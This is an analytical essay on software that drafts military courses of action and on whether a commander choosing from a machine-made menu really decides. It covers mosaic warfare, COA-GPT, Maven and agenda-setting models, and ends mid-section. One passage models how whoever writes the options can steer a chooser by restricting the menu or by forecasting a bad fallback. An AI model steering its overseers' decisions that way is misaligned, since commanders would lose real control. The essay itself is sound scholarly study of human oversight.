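# Machine-generated options and human choice in military command decisions

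## How software composes courses of action for a commander

A course of action (COA) is a candidate plan for a military task, setting out which forces do what, where, when and in what order. Commanders have long relied on staff officers to draft and compare such plans and present a few for decision. Software now does a growing share of that work. Some planning programs match weapons to targets, some simulate how an operation might unfold, and some write whole plans. They then present a short list of options to a person, who picks or approves one. The armed forces that use these programs stress that the human decides. Sceptics answer that much of the decision has been made by the time the list appears, because the software has determined which plans the commander sees and how they are scored and displayed. Assessing that argument requires knowing how the programs and their users divide the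 work.

The option set, or menu, consists of the plans that reach the commander, as opposed to all the feasible plans. The option generator produces the menu and may be a human staff, an optimiser (a program that searches for the highest-scoring plan) or a language model. A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. A planner has to assign a sensor, a decision-maker and a weapon to its steps.

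A destroyer can carry out a whole kill chain by itself. Its radar finds an aircraft, its captain decides whether to fire, and its missile shoots the aircraft down. Mosaic warfare, a concept from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, breaks such platforms into many small units with one or two functions each. Software assembles these units into kill chains under human direction and can reassemble them during an operation. In *Mosaic Warfare*, Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) give the example of replacing three destroyers with a frigate and several unmanned vessels.

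### Planning by a human staff

The US Army uses the military decision-making process. The staff first works out what the order requires and what the terrain, the enemy and the available forces allow. The commander then gives guidance, and the staff drafts several courses of action (COAs) based on it. Doctrine requires each COA to be feasible in the time, space and resources available, acceptable in the sacrifice and risk it involves, suitable to the mission, and distinguishable, meaning significantly different from the others. The staff war-games each COA against the enemy's likely reactions, compares the COAs on a set of criteria and briefs the commander, usually with a recommendation. The commander may approve a plan, alter it, reject them all and have the staff start again, or give the staff a different plan to work through. Orders follow once the commander has settled on a plan. The Center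 for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook for junior leaders, has a chapter each on mission analysis and on COA development, analysis and comparison. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) provides planning tools for staff officers.

Staffs do not always follow the spirit of the doctrine. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired major who taught the process, describes staffs habituated to producing one directed COA "with two throwaways". A commander who receives such a briefing sees three plans but has only one real option. Any comparison between software and human staffs has to consider this practice as well as the manual. One difference is that the commander has already asked for the directed COA, and so has personally narrowed the options.

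Army researchers object mainly to the slow pace of planning. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) lists seven steps from receiving the mission to producing orders, and describes current practice as linear and time-consuming.

Mosaic warfare also gives planners many more combinations to manage. A package of five sensors, three command posts and six weapons, all able to work with one another, contains 5 × 3 × 6 = 90 possible kill chains. The self-contained destroyer, counted as one sensor, one captain and one weapon, has one. Clark and colleagues measured a force's complexity by the natural logarithm of this count, which is about 4.5 for the package and 0 for the ship. In the last of their three wargames, the lower quartile of scores for mosaic packages was above the upper quartile for conventional ones. The concept's supporters want this complexity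 because an enemy would have to prepare for every combination or risk meeting one unprepared. But Clark and colleagues concede that commanders and staffs working in the old way would struggle to manage so many pieces. Mosaic warfare therefore depends on planning software, and a commander who came to distrust that software could not easily go back to planning by hand.

### The mosaic procedure, step by step

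Clark, Patt and Schramm wrote their report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute, and DARPA sponsored it. They call their scheme human command and machine control. The system had not been built, but the report remains an unusually explicit account of who would do what.

The commander begins by settling the overall approach to the operation, based on the intent of superiors, and entering task orders through a computer interface. In the version that CSBA tried out, a task order gave the task's nature, context, priority, timing and location, and the risk the commander would tolerate. The commander also selects an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness. All the later steps depend on these human decisions. For example, a low estimate of the enemy will make a small force look adequate.

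The software first identifies which forces the commander can communicate with and limits their number to what one person can manage. It excludes forces that are too hard to reach or that the tasks do not require. The commander then chooses which of the remaining units the software may use, a real choice but one limited to the forces the software has kept. Clark and colleagues call this arrangement "context-centric C3" (for command, control and communications) because the chain of command adapts to the communications available at the time, whereas armies usually try to build a network to suit the chain of command.

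Next the software queries each unit, which replies with a "bid", a packet of data about how near it is, how fast it can move, what condition it is in, which of the needed functions it has and how likely it is to succeed. Clark and colleagues compare the exchange to a ride-hailing service, which gives a trip to the driver who has a suitable car and can arrive soonest. In the trial version, the commander ranked the tasks, and the software went through them in that order, holding a kind of auction for each to decide which unit would do it.

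The software builds kill chains from the bids, tests them in simulation and proposes "one or more COAs" (courses of action). At this stage, a COA specifies the package of units, the tactics and the movements for every task the force is to carry out at the same time. The software eliminates nearly all the possible plans at this point, with no human taking part. Clark and colleagues consider this a strength because the software could assess combinations exhaustively, which a human staff could not. In *Gaining Decision-Making Advantage through Force Design and Mission Integration*, Walton reused their diagram under a heading that calls for a command scheme that "assesses entire option space".

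Software that searches every combination may assess each one fairly roughly. Clark and colleagues point out that model builders must trade fidelity against running time, and that a detailed model that takes minutes is no help with a decision due in seconds. They suggest machine-learned models that predict results quickly from data on earlier actions.

The commander and staff then check the plans against the strategy and guidance from higher command. If a plan is satisfactory, the commander selects it, and either human staff or, in later versions, the software sends out the orders. If none is, the commander changes the task orders and runs the system again. In an example from Clark and colleagues, the commander's preferred plan is infeasible given the enemy's strength and the available units. They regard the loop as a benefit because it lets commanders focus on the shape of the operation instead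 of working out how to attack each target. They classify the software as narrow AI because it works within the commander's task orders. They would consider a system general AI if it determined the tasks, wrote its own orders and approved the resulting plan, but they do not propose one.

According to the report, some of the COAs will be unfamiliar because the software may combine units in ways no staff would normally consider. A few of these may even have a lower probability of success than standard tactics, yet work better in practice because the enemy does not expect them. It is awkward to ask a commander to approve such a plan on a machine's recommendation, and Clark and colleagues name trust as a key challenge. They propose that the system explain its COAs, and that forces introduce it first as an adviser and only later let it manage execution. They add that machine learning makes explanation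 harder, because it is not easy to trace a learned model's predictions back to the data that went in.

Each re-run also takes time, which reduces the speed advantage that justified the system. While the commander reviews plans or decides which forces to release, units may move out of position, lose contact or be destroyed. Clark and colleagues are probably right to expect a much shorter delay than in traditional planning. Still, under this procedure, a commander who rejects a plan always has to wait longer than one who accepts the first.

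CSBA used a simplified version in the three wargames, which were set around 2035. A stand-in for the control system gave every planning cell three COAs per turn, each with a "figure of merit," a single number that combined the force's effectiveness against the enemy with the plan's fit to the task order. Players who disliked all three could not create their own and had to adjust the task orders and run the system again. Clark and colleagues defend this rule as a guard against falling back on predictable habits. The rule is the sharpest departure from the staff process, in which a commander can always substitute a different plan.

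The players could change the estimate of the enemy, the priorities among tasks, the preference for manned or unmanned units and the amount of reconnaissance, and they formed some idea of how the system worked by watching its proposals change. They regarded its drafts as "85 percent solutions" and spent their time refining them. They planned faster and more consistently than a conventional team, but they also tended to accept the proposed forces and tactics without much question. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the crudeness of the stand-in, which had no real simulation behind it and held only very simplified data on the units. That explanation is odd, because a crude system ought to invite more questions, although the players may have had too little detail to question. In addition, the enemy followed a script, and the mosaic side had more people than the conventional one. The games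 are decent evidence that planners can work quickly in this way, but they provide little evidence about whether the planners chose well among the options.

### Plans drafted by a language model

A second kind of option generator uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to write a plan directly from a description of the situation, without bids or exhaustive search. The US Army Research Laboratory's main experiment with this approach is COA-GPT. The paper *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes the first version, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo.

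Instead of retraining the model, they put everything it needed into the prompt: the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of every friendly and hostile unit with its type and position. In some runs they added an image of the map. The only doctrine in the prompt was a list of six forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. For every COA, the model had to give each friendly unit exactly one command, either to move to a point and fight whatever it met on the way, or to engage a particular enemy unit. It also had to explain why the plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are tests that officers on a human staff would apply to a draft themselves.

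As first published, COA-GPT shows the commander a name for each plan, a short statement of its purpose and a map with arrows. The commander picks one and types corrections, and the model redrafts it. The system simulates the plan and reports how it performed only after the commander has approved a final version. In the mosaic scheme, simulation comes before the menu and determines which plans are on it.

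Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by four bridges, destroy seventeen enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The score was simple:

score = 10 × (bridge crossings + enemy units destroyed − retreats over a bridge − friendly units lost)

so that one friendly unit lost cancelled one enemy unit destroyed. For each version of the system they generated five plans and simulated each of them ten times. Working from text alone and without human corrections, COA-GPT on average outscored earlier programs that had learned the scenario by reinforcement learning, the best of them over 112,000 simulated battles. With corrections, the best version came within 3.4% of the mean score of a human expert. It also lost more friendly units than the other methods, while the expert lost the fewest.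 Goecks and Waytowich suspect that the cause lay in the set-up, since COA-GPT's units kept their opening command to the end, whereas the expert and the rival programs could redirect theirs throughout.

To keep the comparison fair, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two human corrections for every plan. One told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The other assigned the scout unit to one bridge and split most of the remaining force into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit. These are substantial tactical ideas, so part of the improvement in the score is due to the person who thought of them. The experiment shows that a language model can draft a workable plan in seconds and revise it as directed, though the enemy mostly stayed in fixed defensive positions. It does not show how people choose among several plans, because the researchers requested only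 one at a time.

GPT-4-Turbo is now a very old model, and researchers have since developed COA-GPT further. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) reports that the system was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's largest experimental exercise, at Fort Irwin in California from 17 to 29 July 2026. Leaders at several levels can now direct it by drawing on a shared map, and researchers can swap one AI component for another without rebuilding the rest. The laboratory hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. It published the statement before the exercise ended, gave no results, and still calls COA-GPT a testbed. It leaves some questions for later work, including how generative AI shifts the responsibilities of planning staffs.

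McDowell and colleagues, writing from the same laboratory, imagine a future suite of programs that generates, analyses and compares COAs all at once, rather than in sequence as the staff process does. Commanders and staffs at higher headquarters might use it to work through hundreds of friendly and enemy plans, while for a single commander in the field it would act more as a recommender. Personnel could adjust the selection criteria, for instance by giving more weight to the capture of some asset, and would make the final choice. The paper illustrates the idea with short fictional accounts by future soldiers. In one, a major under attack receives three alternatives in order of expected success, sees that the first two rate much higher than the third, and analyses only those two. The scene is meant to be encouraging, but it also shows, without comment, that a ranking can lead a commander to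 disregard an option that is still on the screen.

### Systems already in service

The software that American forces use today mostly does something narrower. Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, grew out of a 2017 project to apply AI to drone footage and other intelligence. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how computer-vision models find possible targets in live video or satellite images and mark them with a yellow box. The user selects a target, and a recommendation algorithm can then propose and rank the assets that might strike it. The user compares these by time to strike, distance and fuel, chooses one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the effect. The user therefore chooses both the target and the weapon from lists that software has prepared.

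Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has described this as going from a target to a course of action (COA) in a single system, where operators once needed eight or nine. He uses the term loosely, since a Maven recommendation pairs one target with one asset, which a staff officer would consider a fragment of a COA. Language models are starting to support broader planning. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible COAs. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield, received proposed COAs and carried one forward in the same window, though these features were still planned at the time.

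Maven has also reduced the number of people needed for targeting. CSIS quote an assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. The smaller cell probably also leaves fewer people in a position to notice a missing option and argue for it. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, which a senior Pentagon official connected with the campaign against Iran. In March the deputy defense secretary had ordered the department to make Maven a formal programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

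The newest addition is Agent Network, which the Pentagon unveiled on 25 June 2026 as the second of seven "pace-setting projects" in its AI strategy, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Its agents are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little prompting. The Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) promises in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds". Palantir and a newer firm, Lumbra, supply the technology. The department states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*,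 reported continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents. Testing will continue throughout development and fielding, so producing options within seconds is still a goal.

The announcement leaves out how many options a commander will see, how the agents will arrive at them, and whether the commander can retrieve the ones they dropped. It does imply a change in where planning starts. In Clark and colleagues' scheme, a commander must first write a task order, whereas agents that scan all the time can present options before the commander asks for any.

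## The argument that choosing the options is most of the decision

The sceptics' case against machine-made menus rests on four premises:

1. Selection: the option generator discards nearly all the feasible plans before any person looks at them.
2. Value: which plans it discards depends on value judgments that competent officers could dispute, such as how much risk to a unit an hour's gain is worth.
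3. Confinement: the commander seldom leaves the menu, and its presentation affects which plan the commander picks.
4. Opacity: the commander cannot work out, in the time available, what the generator discarded or why.

The sceptics conclude that the choice is nominal, meaning that the commander formally decides but contributes little to the outcome.

The argument needs all four premises. Selection alone proves little, since anyone who buys a house visits only a handful of the thousands for sale. The sceptics must also show that some plans were discarded because of disputable values, since losing plans that are hopeless by any standard would not matter. The other two premises are that commanders rarely order plans from outside the list and that they cannot see what is missing from it. A commander who often ordered other plans would not be limited by the list, and one who could see what was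 missing could ask for it.

Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion does not follow. If one of the three plans offered exposes a battalion to heavy losses and another gives up a town, the commander's choice matters a great deal, whatever the software did beforehand. The weaker claim that the software has made most of the decision is easier to defend, but "most" needs a measure. Suppose there are 90 feasible plans, as many as the kill chains in Clark and colleagues' sample package, and the software shows three. On their logarithmic scale, narrowing 90 plans to one counts as ln 90, about 4.5. The software's cut to three accounts for ln (90/3), about 3.4, and the commander's choice for ln 3, about 1.1, so the software has done about three quarters of the narrowing.

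That figure treats all plans as equally worth having, which they are not. A more useful measure is what the commander loses by the commander's own standards:

loss = V(best feasible plan) − V(best plan on the menu)

where V is the value the commander would put on a plan after examining it properly. The loss can be zero when the software has discarded 87 plans out of 90, and large when it has discarded only one.

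### Who makes the argument and who resists it

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) gives the clearest statement of the selection premise. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes a "triage trap", in which people never see the alternative, from automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice when it is wrong. In a 2003 example of automation bias, Patriot missile crews had human observations that contradicted automated threat classifications but trusted the classifications, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. Talbert saw something like a triage trap in a training exercise, when an AI system monitoring hotel cameras gave low priority to footage of a disguised man leaving by a side exit. An analyst found him by rewinding the footage, but only after another sensor suggested that he had left the building. This is a single anecdote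 about searching for a person rather than choosing a plan, but it shows how an omission can stay hidden until something outside the system points to it.

Bode (2026), a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, comes closest to the conclusion. At a UN meeting in Geneva, she described "nominal human control", in which people appear to perform important legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so. Her description supports opacity and part of confinement. But the problem she describes does not depend on how many plans the software discarded, since a person with ten seconds to read a single unprocessed report could be in the same position.

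Dorsey (2025) argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* that software may show a commander a few courses of action without revealing how many others exist, how it ranked them or whether they are the best. Dorsey is chiefly concerned with proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The law doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, but a program that scores plans on both has to use some ratio between them. Dorsey draws on the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who argues that such technology gives its operators an illusion of moral certainty.

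Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, point out that the debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons and neglected decision-support systems. Pentagon policy has the same gap, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*, because Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover software that gives commanders ranked courses of action. They reject the presumption that such software preserves human judgment because it only shapes the use of force. The concern also extends beyond the military. Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, observed that algorithms increasingly determine the options people choose from in many areas of life.

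The Red Cross is more guarded. Arthur Holland Michel, in the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), holds that decision support systems do not make decisions, though they often influence them significantly. The ICRC warns in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a person who attacks based solely on a system's output becomes a "human rubber stamp". But it also expects well-designed tools to help commanders avoid civilian harm, for instance by informing the choice of weapon. On this view, machine-generated options can lead to rubber-stamping or to better-informed decisions, depending on how the commander uses them.

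Some writers reject the argument. The Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity* reasons that the US Army keeps a human in the loop, "which means the commander's decision is his or her own". Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* makes a similar point about targeting, where commanders retain authority over acceptable risk. Both infer from the commander's authority that the commander's judgment determines the result. Proponents of the argument dispute that inference, so restating the commander's authority does not answer them.

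*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives a better reason for caution, arguing that criticisms of one type of military system often do not transfer to another. The selection premise fits the mosaic software, which searches a huge number of combinations. It fits Maven less well when only a few aircraft are within reach of a target and the user can look at them all. Its wording does not fit COA-GPT at all, because COA-GPT never forms the other plans and so cannot discard them. To include COA-GPT, the premise has to cover plans that no person or machine considered, and this change matters when these systems are compared with human staffs.

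### Nominal and substantive choice

A choice is substantive when the person's own judgment affects the outcome and could have led to a different one. Most choices fall between nominal and substantive, and a choice can be substantive in only one respect. A commander may really decide which of three bridges to attack but have no say in whether to cross the river, because every plan crosses it.

This is separate from the legal authority to give the order, which the commander has even without reading the plan.

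Influence over a decision differs from causal control of the outcome. If no unit moves until the commander presses a key, the commander has causal control, even if they approve everything by reflex and their judgment has no effect. By contrast, a designer who sets a scoring rule may influence hundreds of operations without being able to order any of them. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, the US National Defense University's research institute, predicts that as systems become more autonomous, human authority will have more of its effect in design and authorisation, and will spread across designers, commanders and operators.

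Finally, responsibility concerns who must answer for the result. The ICRC insists that people must judge the lawfulness of the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out, and that they remain accountable for those judgments. A commander who approves a plan without reading it may be to blame for not reading it, so showing that a choice was nominal does not excuse the person who made it.

Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* proposes a stricter standard, under which a decision is a person's own only if the reasoning behind it is too. Hardly any commander would meet this standard, because commanders rely on a logistics officer's reasoning about fuel and an intelligence officer's reasoning about the enemy. They still decide whether to advance. For that decision to be their own, it seems enough that they have their own reasons and that these could have changed the plan.

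Three cases test the definitions. In the first, a staff and a program independently produce the same three plans, and the same commander studies them for the same length of time. The choice is equally substantive in both situations because the commander brings the same judgment to the same plans. Any difference has to come from outside the plans themselves. With the staff, the commander may have given guidance beforehand, may know the planners' habits, and can ask the operations officer what the planners left out. If the program allows as much, the difference disappears, so a choice is not nominal merely because a machine wrote the options.

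Suppose the menu contains the plan the commander would have devised. The loss is zero, but the choice may still not be substantive. A commander who recognises the plan as the right one, and would have objected had it been missing, has exercised judgment. Another might take it only because it is at the top of the list, and would have taken any other plan listed there. Only the first has made a substantive choice, but both end up with the same good plan, so good results are weak evidence of human judgment.

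In the last case, the menu lacks one plan that the commander would have preferred. If the commander notices the gap and has the plan drawn up, the menu does not confine the choice. Otherwise, the commander will compare the three plans carefully and choose the best of them. That choice is substantive, but the generator has ruled out the plan the commander would have wanted most. The sceptics' argument is strongest here, where the commander may feel no constraint at all.

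### Whether missing options matter to a choice one endorses

Philosophers have long asked whether it matters if a person lacks an option they do not want. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke imagined a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with someone he longs to see, and is locked in. He wakes, is glad of the company and stays. Locke held that he stays voluntarily, although he is not free to leave.

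Harry Frankfurt, in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), applied a similar idea to blame. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and can make him do it, but will step in only if he sees that Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet Frankfurt thought him fully responsible, because Black's presence played no part in why Jones acted. Philosophers still dispute whether such cases succeed, partly because some doubt that Black could know in advance what Jones will decide.

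If Locke and Frankfurt are right, a commander who wants a plan for good reasons, and would have wanted it with every alternative available, decides voluntarily and is responsible for the result, even if the options left out a plan. But neither Jones nor the man in the room makes a substantive choice as defined here, because Black would have intervened if Jones had decided differently, and the locked door would have kept the man from leaving. These points are consistent because Locke was asking what makes an act voluntary and Frankfurt was asking what makes a person responsible. Armed forces put a commander in charge of planning software partly as a safeguard, and the value of that safeguard depends on what would happen if the plan were bad and the commander thought so.

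The comparison with a menu also fails in one respect, because an option generator always acts, often before the commander has settled on a preference. Locke's man longed for the company before anyone locked the door, and Black never has to act. In the case of the missing plan, the commander sincerely endorses the chosen plan, but only as better than the other two shown, and would drop it on seeing the omitted fourth. The omission does no harm to a decision if the commander would still endorse the chosen plan after seeing what the generator left out. Otherwise, the commander's sincerity does not justify the menu.

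### Human staffs filter too

The most serious general objection is that all this was true of human staffs. A staff drafts three plans out of a practically unlimited number. Its officers' views about acceptable risk influence what they draft, the commander often takes their recommendation, and nobody keeps a list of the plans that never occurred to them. If the four premises make a choice nominal, then commanders with good staffs have been making nominal choices for two centuries. Few people believe that, so either the premises prove too much or something about software makes them worse. (Some staffs also rig the menu on purpose, but the objection applies even to honest ones.)

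An exercise at the US Army War College shows how human filtering works. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe Army strategists in training who drew up a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack on 1 July 2025. Their proposals did not mention Taiwan. The lead facilitator had seen the same omission in student papers ever since Taiwan dropped out of the news. The students' AI tool, Donovan, which ran on the now outdated GPT-4o, did not mention Taiwan either. Wilcox and Metcalf blame the model's inability to reason beyond its data. But the students had made the same omission, apparently because Taiwan was no longer in the news, and it took an experienced person outside the group to notice.

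The exercise is relevant to one proposed difference between a staff and a program, which is that the staff shares the commander's training. A commander went to the same schools as the staff and can often guess what they would leave out, whereas a program's omissions may follow no familiar pattern. This makes a staff easier to correct. But because of their shared training, the commander and staff also tend to overlook the same things, and software that combines units in unfamiliar ways could suggest some of the options they miss.

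Software and a human staff differ less in how many plans they exclude than in how they exclude them. Software may reject thousands of plans while a staff rejects five, but the staff also excludes thousands by never considering them. A scoring rule can remove the same kind of plan every time, while a staff's omissions vary with who is in the room and how tired they are.

A more important difference between staff officers and machines is how readily people question them. *When human in the loop isn't the same as human control* summarises James Johnson's argument that people under stress treat a machine's output as an instrument reading, whereas they would debate a colleague's opinion. Wilcox and Metcalf add that good staff officers "own" a problem because their work affects the commander's decision and soldiers' lives. An officer with something at stake may volunteer a doubt that nobody asked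 about. Users can now question a language model too, so the difference is mainly whether they do and how far they can rely on the answer.

Time pressure makes decisions harder for everyone involved. After a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians on 29 August 2021, the head of Central Command said there had been no "luxury of time" to study the pattern of life at the site. An article on Wavell Room, a British military site, cites the strike to argue that time helps people develop options throughout the process, and that saving minutes for the final decision does not make up for losing that time. But faster software could also give a commander time to ask for a second set of options. Talbert seems right to put most of the blame on institutions that reward speed and treat deliberation as delay.

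Many commands can share one option generator, and this is the difference from a human staff that is hardest to dismiss. A badly chosen weight in the shared software can affect all of them on the same day, whereas a staff's blind spot affects one headquarters. The ICRC also warns that when several systems feed into one process, an error in one can cascade through the rest. Army staffs share a doctrine, but they apply it unevenly, which gives some protection against shared errors. However, the software's owners can also correct a fault everywhere at once.

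One reply is to make the program work more like a well-directed staff. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026) agree with the sceptics that final approval comes too late, because the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets. They propose building the commander's intent into the software from the start, so that human choices limit the automated ones. If that worked, the generator would discard plans according to the commander's values, and the value premise would be much weaker. But it would work only to the extent that the commander could state those values in advance.

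### Evidence that would test each premise

Because of the staff objection, researchers need to show that a premise holds for software and also find out how far it holds for a competent staff given the same task.

To study selection, researchers could ask experienced officers to compare a sample of discarded plans with the best plan on the menu, without knowing where the plans came from, and record how often they prefer a discarded one. That would estimate the loss defined above. A count of discarded plans is easy to obtain but less informative. Researchers could test the value premise by varying the software's priorities within the range that serving commanders would defend. If the software offered the same three plans every time, the disputable values would have made no difference to the menu.

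Confinement is harder to measure, because a commander who always accepts one of the options offered may have been given good ones. Researchers would have to ask commanders for their preferred plan first, later offer them a list without it, and see who asks for it. The existing evidence is limited and mixed. In CSBA's wargames, players tended to accept the proposed tactics, but the rules barred them from writing their own. At the War College on 18 July 2025, a team built on Donovan's first plan and realised only after thirty minutes of play that it ignored limits on resources. One member still objected that "The machine said it was okay." In the exercise on the Chinese cyber-attack, however, the students ended with a much less aggressive policy than the one Donovan first recommended. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

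The test for opacity is simple enough to add to any exercise. Right after the decision, the commander names the main alternatives that were left off the menu and explains why each was omitted. Researchers then check these answers against the software's logs or the staff's notes.

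## The power of whoever writes the list of options

For half a century, political scientists have studied people who write the options that others choose from, mainly in legislatures and local referendums. Agenda-setting power is their term for the influence someone gains over an outcome by deciding which alternatives the chooser may consider. A person can hold this power without a vote or any authority to decide. Formal models show how strong this power is and what limits it.

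### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses referendums in which a school board or public agency proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject the proposal, spending goes to a fallback level that the law has set in advance, such as zero or last year's figure. Voters cannot choose the budget they like best, because nobody else may propose one.

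The reasoning carries over to a single commander. Suppose the question is how many kilometres a brigade should push its front line forward. The commander's ideal is 4, since a longer advance would stretch supplies, and the planner who writes the only plan favours 10. If the commander refuses the plan, the line stays at 0. Suppose also that the commander minds going too far exactly as much as falling short. The commander will then accept a plan that puts the line at x whenever x is at least as close to 4 as the fallback q:

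|x − 4| ≤ |q − 4|

With q = 0, the commander accepts anything from 0 to 8. The planner knows this and offers 8, the acceptable plan closest to 10. The commander approves it freely and with full information, yet ends up no better off than by doing nothing. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. A cautious planner would offer 7.9.)

Suppose the enemy will push the line back 2 km if the brigade waits. The fallback becomes −2, the commander accepts anything from −2 to 10, and the planner gets the full 10. If the fallback q is no higher than the commander's ideal, the planner offers the smaller of 8 − q and 10.

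| Line if the commander refuses (q) | Plans the commander accepts | Planner's offer | Distance from the commander's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 only | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 8 | 4 |
| −2 | −2 to 10 | 10 | 6 |
| −4 | −4 to 12 | 10 | 6 |

Urgency therefore gives more power to the planner who writes the options. For each kilometre the brigade would lose by waiting, the planner's offer moves a kilometre further from what the commander wants, until it reaches what the planner wants. Romer and Rosenthal's main model has no such limit because the proposer always wants more money, but they show that a proposer with an ideal point stops there.

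Their example is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, although standard cost-benefit analysis suggests the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters will approve a sum that every one of them would like to reduce.

Whoever writes the options in a headquarters may have a further advantage. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, voters know the fallback and the proposer cannot change it. But the staff or program that drafts a commander's plans often also forecasts what will happen if the brigade waits. A forecast that the line will fall back to −2 affects the commander's choice as much as a real threat would, even if the forecast is wrong.

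However, a commander can usually amend a plan or send it back, which Romer and Rosenthal's voters cannot. The option-writer's power then depends on how much the commander loses by asking for a different plan. Suppose the commander's ideal is 4 km, and getting it would mean a delay as bad as missing it by 1 km. The commander will accept only offers between 3 and 5 km, so the planner can get no more than 5. Software that redrafts in seconds should therefore weaken the option-writer. But this helps only if the redraft is closer to what the commander wants, and a commander who runs the same program again gets another offer from the same writer.

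Romer and Rosenthal also show that most voters may be better off if the agency can raise some tax without asking them, a result they call seemingly perverse. This is because the agency can then no longer threaten them with no service at all. The military counterpart would be a standing order to take some modest action if no decision arrives. In the example, an order that moves the line to 2 in the meantime cuts the planner's best offer from 8 to 6.

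### The order of votes

When a group decides by vote, the option-writer may be able to influence the result through the order of the votes, without leaving any option out. Suppose three officers on a coalition staff vote on plans X, Y and Z. One ranks them X, Y, Z, another Z, X, Y, and the last Y, Z, X. Lecture slides from the University of Georgia's *Multidimensional Spatial Voting* use these rankings to show that majority preferences can form a cycle: two of the three prefer Z to X, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer X to Y. If the officers vote on two plans at a time and drop the loser, the chair can pick the winner by holding it back until the last vote. To get X, the chair first puts Y against Z, and Y wins that vote but loses the next one to X.

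In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) proved that such circles are normal when the options differ in more than one respect, such as speed and risk. If every option loses to at least one other, a chain of majority votes can lead from any option to any other. The chain can even end at a plan that every voter likes less than some other available plan. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the result to much weaker assumptions about what voters want. In practice the chair has less freedom. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller found that it is much easier to steer votes towards the centre of the voters' views than away from it, so plausible agendas probably end near the centre.

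McKelvey's result does not apply to a lone commander with consistent preferences. A commander who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z, so he or she will choose X whenever it is offered, whatever the order. (Order can still sway an individual for psychological reasons, but that is a different effect.) In a group, the order can change the outcome even if each member's preferences are consistent.

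The staff habit of comparing plans in pairs, and preferring the one that wins on more criteria, can bring the circle back. Suppose the three rankings above belong to three criteria instead of three officers: X is fastest, Z is safest and Y is most likely to surprise the enemy. Each plan then loses to one of the others, just as it did with the officers. Adding up weighted scores avoids the problem, but somebody then has to choose the weights.

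### Why a chooser might accept a restricted menu

The US House of Representatives often forbids amendments to a committee's bill, although a majority of the House could refuse this restriction. These models make it look foolish to let anyone else control the options, but Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, argued that the House gains from the restriction because it rewards committees for becoming experts.

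In their model, the outcome of a policy is the policy plus an unknown amount between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The House wants an outcome of 0 and the committee wants a slightly higher one. The committee can find out the unknown amount, but this takes work. The House sees whether the committee has done the work and has to guess from the bill what it found. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual outcome and the outcome that side wants.

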